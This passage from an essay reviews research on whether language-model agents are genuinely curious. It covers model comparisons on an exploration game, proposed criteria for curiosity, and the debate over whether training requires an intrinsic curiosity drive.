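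The contrast between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most useful result for judging convergence. Both were leading models in 2025, yet GPT-5 mostly repeated what it knew, while Gemini 2.5 Pro learned everything. If general ability determined how curious a mind is, they should have behaved more alike. GPT-5 was at a disadvantage because the researchers had set it to reason very little. When they asked it to think step by step, the gap between its game and test scores narrowed, but it chose potions in much the same way. The researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the on-screen version made for people, and their conclusions did not change.

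The results also suggest that imitation matters less than one might expect. If the models had absorbed human curiosity from human writing, they should have explored more like people. Even telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act as student participants made little difference. Repeated runs of the same model also varied much less than people did from one another.

### Varying guesses and acting to learn

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what researchers call curiosity in language-model agents is only variety. A model can produce many different ideas because its developers let it pick words partly at random. An agent studying a new material might generate twenty hypotheses this way and test them in any order. A curious agent would predict each experiment's result under each hypothesis, run the experiment that would teach it most, and use the result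 to choose the next.

Amayuelas and colleagues set four conditions for calling an agent curious. It must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions for what it expects to learn from them, and keep what it has learned after the observations have left its working memory. To be curious in an open-ended way, it must also choose its own questions.

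Amayuelas and colleagues argue partly from the fact that a language model's internal settings stay fixed while it works, so that only its input changes. This does not rule out curiosity, because the knowledge-seeking agent also applies one fixed formula to everything it has observed, and no agent could be more curious. They partly accept this point, allowing that a model can improve its predictions by reading a growing record of what has happened. They base their case on the other two conditions, acting to learn and keeping what it learned.

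The agents on the island nearly meet both. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of a way to make extra cubes from one agent's notes, the average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two. This shows that the agent had been keeping what it learned in its notes. The agent that made a throw while falling was testing a prediction.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether an agent acts in order to learn. The agent chooses between two actions that serve its task about equally well, and it passes if it prefers the more informative one. An agent that values knowledge only as a means could also pass, unless the experimenter makes the informative action slightly worse for the task.

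Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", rather than that it is absent, when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model. Counting a model's questions would not demonstrate curiosity either, because an assistant that asks what assumptions you are making may help you think without wanting to know the answer. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classified the questions that assistants asked in four large collections of conversations, one of which contains replies written by people. Between 17% and 28% of the questions were oriented toward curiosity, such as asking why something happened. Many of the others asked for details of the task or whether to go on. The paper uses "model curiosity" only as a name for behavior.

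### Does training need a curiosity drive?

The models in these studies learned from human text, and some also had character training, so the studies cannot show what task rewards alone would produce. People who think about AI training disagree about what that would be.

On one view, a curiosity drive is practically essential. A superintelligence could work out when to investigate, but a system early in its training cannot plan well. It may also seldom earn a reward for results, so it needs an additional, internal reward for exploring. Developers already use such rewards for hard video games, and much simpler animals than humans seem to have a similar drive. If this view is right, developers would add the drive to advanced AI because training would fail without it.

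On the opposing view, rewarding a system for results is enough to produce curiosity. If investigating helps, the system will learn to do it, just as a chess program learns to protect its queen without a special reward for keeping it. Curiosity would appear only if the world held surprises that the system could learn from and use, and if the system had a memory and enough time to benefit from what it found.

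AI systems can also share what they learn, which animals can do only to a small extent. A kitten has to play because it cannot inherit its mother's skill at hunting, but a robot cat could start with a copy of an expert's mind. A group of robots could even explore without any of them being curious, if each one acted on a different theory of the world and the group kept whichever theory worked.

Curiosity is harder to recognize in AI systems that share their discoveries. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system share everything they learn, and a fact costs $100 to find out and is worth $1 to each copy. The group gains $900 if one copy finds it out. The other 999 don't have to look, so an observer who saw only one of them would see no curiosity. An observer who saw only the copy that looked would see it spend $100 on a fact worth $1 to itself, and might conclude that it values knowledge for its own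 sake.

The two views lead to different predictions:

| Experiment | If training needs a curiosity drive | If reward or shared data is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Train a system with no internal reward for exploring | It stays weak where rewards are rare | It does as well as others, given enough data or copies |
| Let many copies share their experience during training | Each copy still needs the drive | Each copy explores less |
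| Offer the trained system a useless fact at a small price | It may pay, if the drive is still there | It declines, unless training left it with a habit of asking |

Language models learned a great deal from text without exploring anything, which seems to favor the second view. But the text records what curious people had already found out, so human curiosity helped the models learn even though they had none of their own. A fairer test would use a subject on which people have left few records.

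Experiments with internal rewards give mixed evidence. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid of squares, the best of the seven internal rewards they tried worked better than moving at random, but four worked worse, so a poorly designed drive can be worse than none. Some researchers now add "curiosity" bonuses when they train language models to reason, but Amayuelas and colleagues point out that several of these reward the model for unusual output rather than for learning about the world.

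If training needs a curiosity drive, most advanced AI systems will have been curious at some stage, and the convergence claim will gain real support even though developers put the curiosity there. But the drive might not last. Even some people who think it essential early in training expect that developers could turn it off later, once a system plans well enough to recognize when information is useful. If reward is enough without such a drive, terminal curiosity should be common only where investigation was rewarded so regularly that systems came to want it for its own sake.

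The most direct test would be to train systems on tasks alone, with no human text and no reward for exploring, until they were highly capable, and then see whether they would give up reward for facts they knew they could not use. Flimm and colleagues trained small networks on slot machines under those conditions, but the payoffs kept drifting, so new information was nearly always useful. If a far more capable system trained the same way gave up reward for useless facts on many subjects, and kept doing so after it had had time to learn that they never helped, nobody could attribute its curiosity to a developer or a human author.
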